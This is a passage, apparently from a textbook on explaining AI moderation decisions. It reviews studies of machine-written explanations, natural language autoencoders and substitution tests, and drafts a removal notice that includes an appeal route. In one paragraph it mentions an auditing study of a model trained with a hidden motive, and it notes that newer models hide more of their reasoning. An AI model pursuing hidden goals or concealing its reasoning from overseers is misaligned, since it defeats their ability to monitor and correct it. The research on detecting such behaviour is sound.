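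In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) measured performance instead. They used forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption, with SHAP values for the inputs. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the explanations and also acted as the readers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Reader's task | Without text | With text |
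|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7 | 39.2 |
| The same task in a second experiment | 45.0 | 47.9 |
| Predict the effect of changing the inputs | 53.3 | 57.9 |
| Estimate the error after seeing five examples | 36.4 | 40.5 |
| Recognise forecasts based on corrupted data | 30.0 | 15.0 |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. For that task, the researchers replaced earlier weeks' consumption with values that made no sense for the season. The explanations described the resulting SHAP values as if nothing were wrong, and their readers detected half as many bad forecasts.

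The second experiment also included text explanations that belonged to a different forecast. Readers' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Confidence did not differ significantly between the right and wrong explanations, and the increase with the wrong explanation, compared with no text, narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

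These results don't show how people would behave, since the readers were language models, and fairly old ones. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate benefit on the first four tasks. But the failure with corrupted data is worrying for anyone who wants to explain mistakes. A fluent paragraph about how strongly "idiot" suggests abuse could make a mistaken removal look reasonable.

### Turning internal activity into text

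Another approach gives a language model the vectors inside the network instead of scores for words. A natural language autoencoder, a method from Anthropic, starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a vector h and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the vector:

h → description → ĥ

Training adjusts both copies to make ĥ as close to h as possible. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret. But they found that the descriptions became more informative during training.

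The descriptions can be wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a description that attributes the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain them. A reader can catch that error by checking the text, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes rather than rely on single claims, and try to confirm their findings by other methods. In one test, an auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

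A post on the forum LessWrong, *interpretability is becoming increasingly uninterpretable*, objects that such methods explain one opaque model with another. The second copy partly answers this objection, because a description that omits most of the information should lead to a poor reconstruction. But a person may still misunderstand a description that leads to a good one.

The news site could use this method only if its classifier were built on a generative model, since BERT can't write descriptions. Even an accurate description would show what information a vector contains, not what the label depends on. Suppose the final vector were described as "someone denying that another person is an idiot". An engineer would learn that the model had encoded the negation but that the last layer was using it poorly. The commenter might take the description as proof that the site knew the comment was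 harmless.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic wants to monitor the internal activity of its models. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss more problems. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity. A site should be cautious about describing this activity in a notice, because a commenter, unlike a specialist who uses such methods, can't investigate a doubtful result.

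### Testing what a text claims

The main objection to generated explanations is that fluent writing makes them more plausible without making them more faithful. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that readers treat fluency itself as a sign of credibility. However, a sentence can also make a definite claim that someone can test, while a dark shade on a word leaves its meaning open. Suppose a language model writes that the filter reacted mainly to "idiot", gave little importance to "not" and found the short, blunt wording hostile. An engineer can test each part:

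| Claim | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Idiot" was the main cause | Replace it with "expert" | The score falls from 0.82 to 0.05, which supports the claim |
| "Not" had little effect | Delete it | The score rises only to 0.91, which supports the claim |
| Blunt wording counted against the comment | Change it to "Thanks for your help, you are clearly not an idiot" | The score is 0.81, which gives no support |

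The engineer should delete the claim about blunt wording. Some claims, such as "the filter took your comment as sarcasm", are harder to test because no single edit changes only the sarcasm, so it is safer to leave them out. Testing also can't ensure that the text mentions everything important, so someone has to check for omissions. All of this has to happen before the commenter sees the explanation, because the commenter can't run the tests.

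### From inspection to notice

The engineer's work on the removed comment might go as follows. Head A's attention map shows a dark "idiot", which suggests that the word caused the removal. The engineer tests this by deleting words and then by substituting "expert" and "author", which both bring the score down to 0.05 or less. A comment about Dostoevsky's novel scores 0.08, so the notice must not suggest that the word always leads to removal. The engineer then writes two sentences:

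> We don't allow insults, and our automatic filter removed "You are not an idiot" because it contains the word "idiot". It would not have removed "You are not an expert". The filter can make mistakes with denials, so if you didn't mean this as an insult, you can select "Appeal" and a moderator will read your comment.

Some of this comes from the classifier and some from the organisation:

| Part of the notice | Source | Basis |
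|---|---|---|
| The site doesn't allow insults | Organisation | Its published rules |
| The filter removes comments automatically | Organisation | Its decision to act on any score above 0.5 |
| The word "idiot" caused the removal | Classifier | The substitution tests |
| "You are not an expert" would have stayed up | Both | The classifier's score of 0.05 and the organisation's threshold |
| The filter can misread denials | Classifier, compared with moderators' judgement | The test in which it removed 141 of 200 denied insults |
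| A moderator will read an appeal | Organisation | Its procedure and staffing |

The attention map helped the engineer choose a test but provides no evidence for anything in the notice. An engineer without access to the model's internals could have written the same two sentences.

People should be able to appeal even if they don't understand the explanation. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts about explanations under the GDPR. Several participants found SHAP charts confusing, and one said written text was easier to understand. A participant also said that customers can contest a decision without understanding the explanation. Customers still need to know where to send the appeal and that someone will read it.

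A program could send such notices automatically by trying several substitutes for each word and filling in a template when one brings the score below the threshold. Changing one word at a time would fail for "You stupid idiot", where either insult is enough for removal, so the program would also have to try changing two words at once. If it still found no simple edit, the notice should say that the filter responded to the comment as a whole, give the rule, and explain how to appeal.
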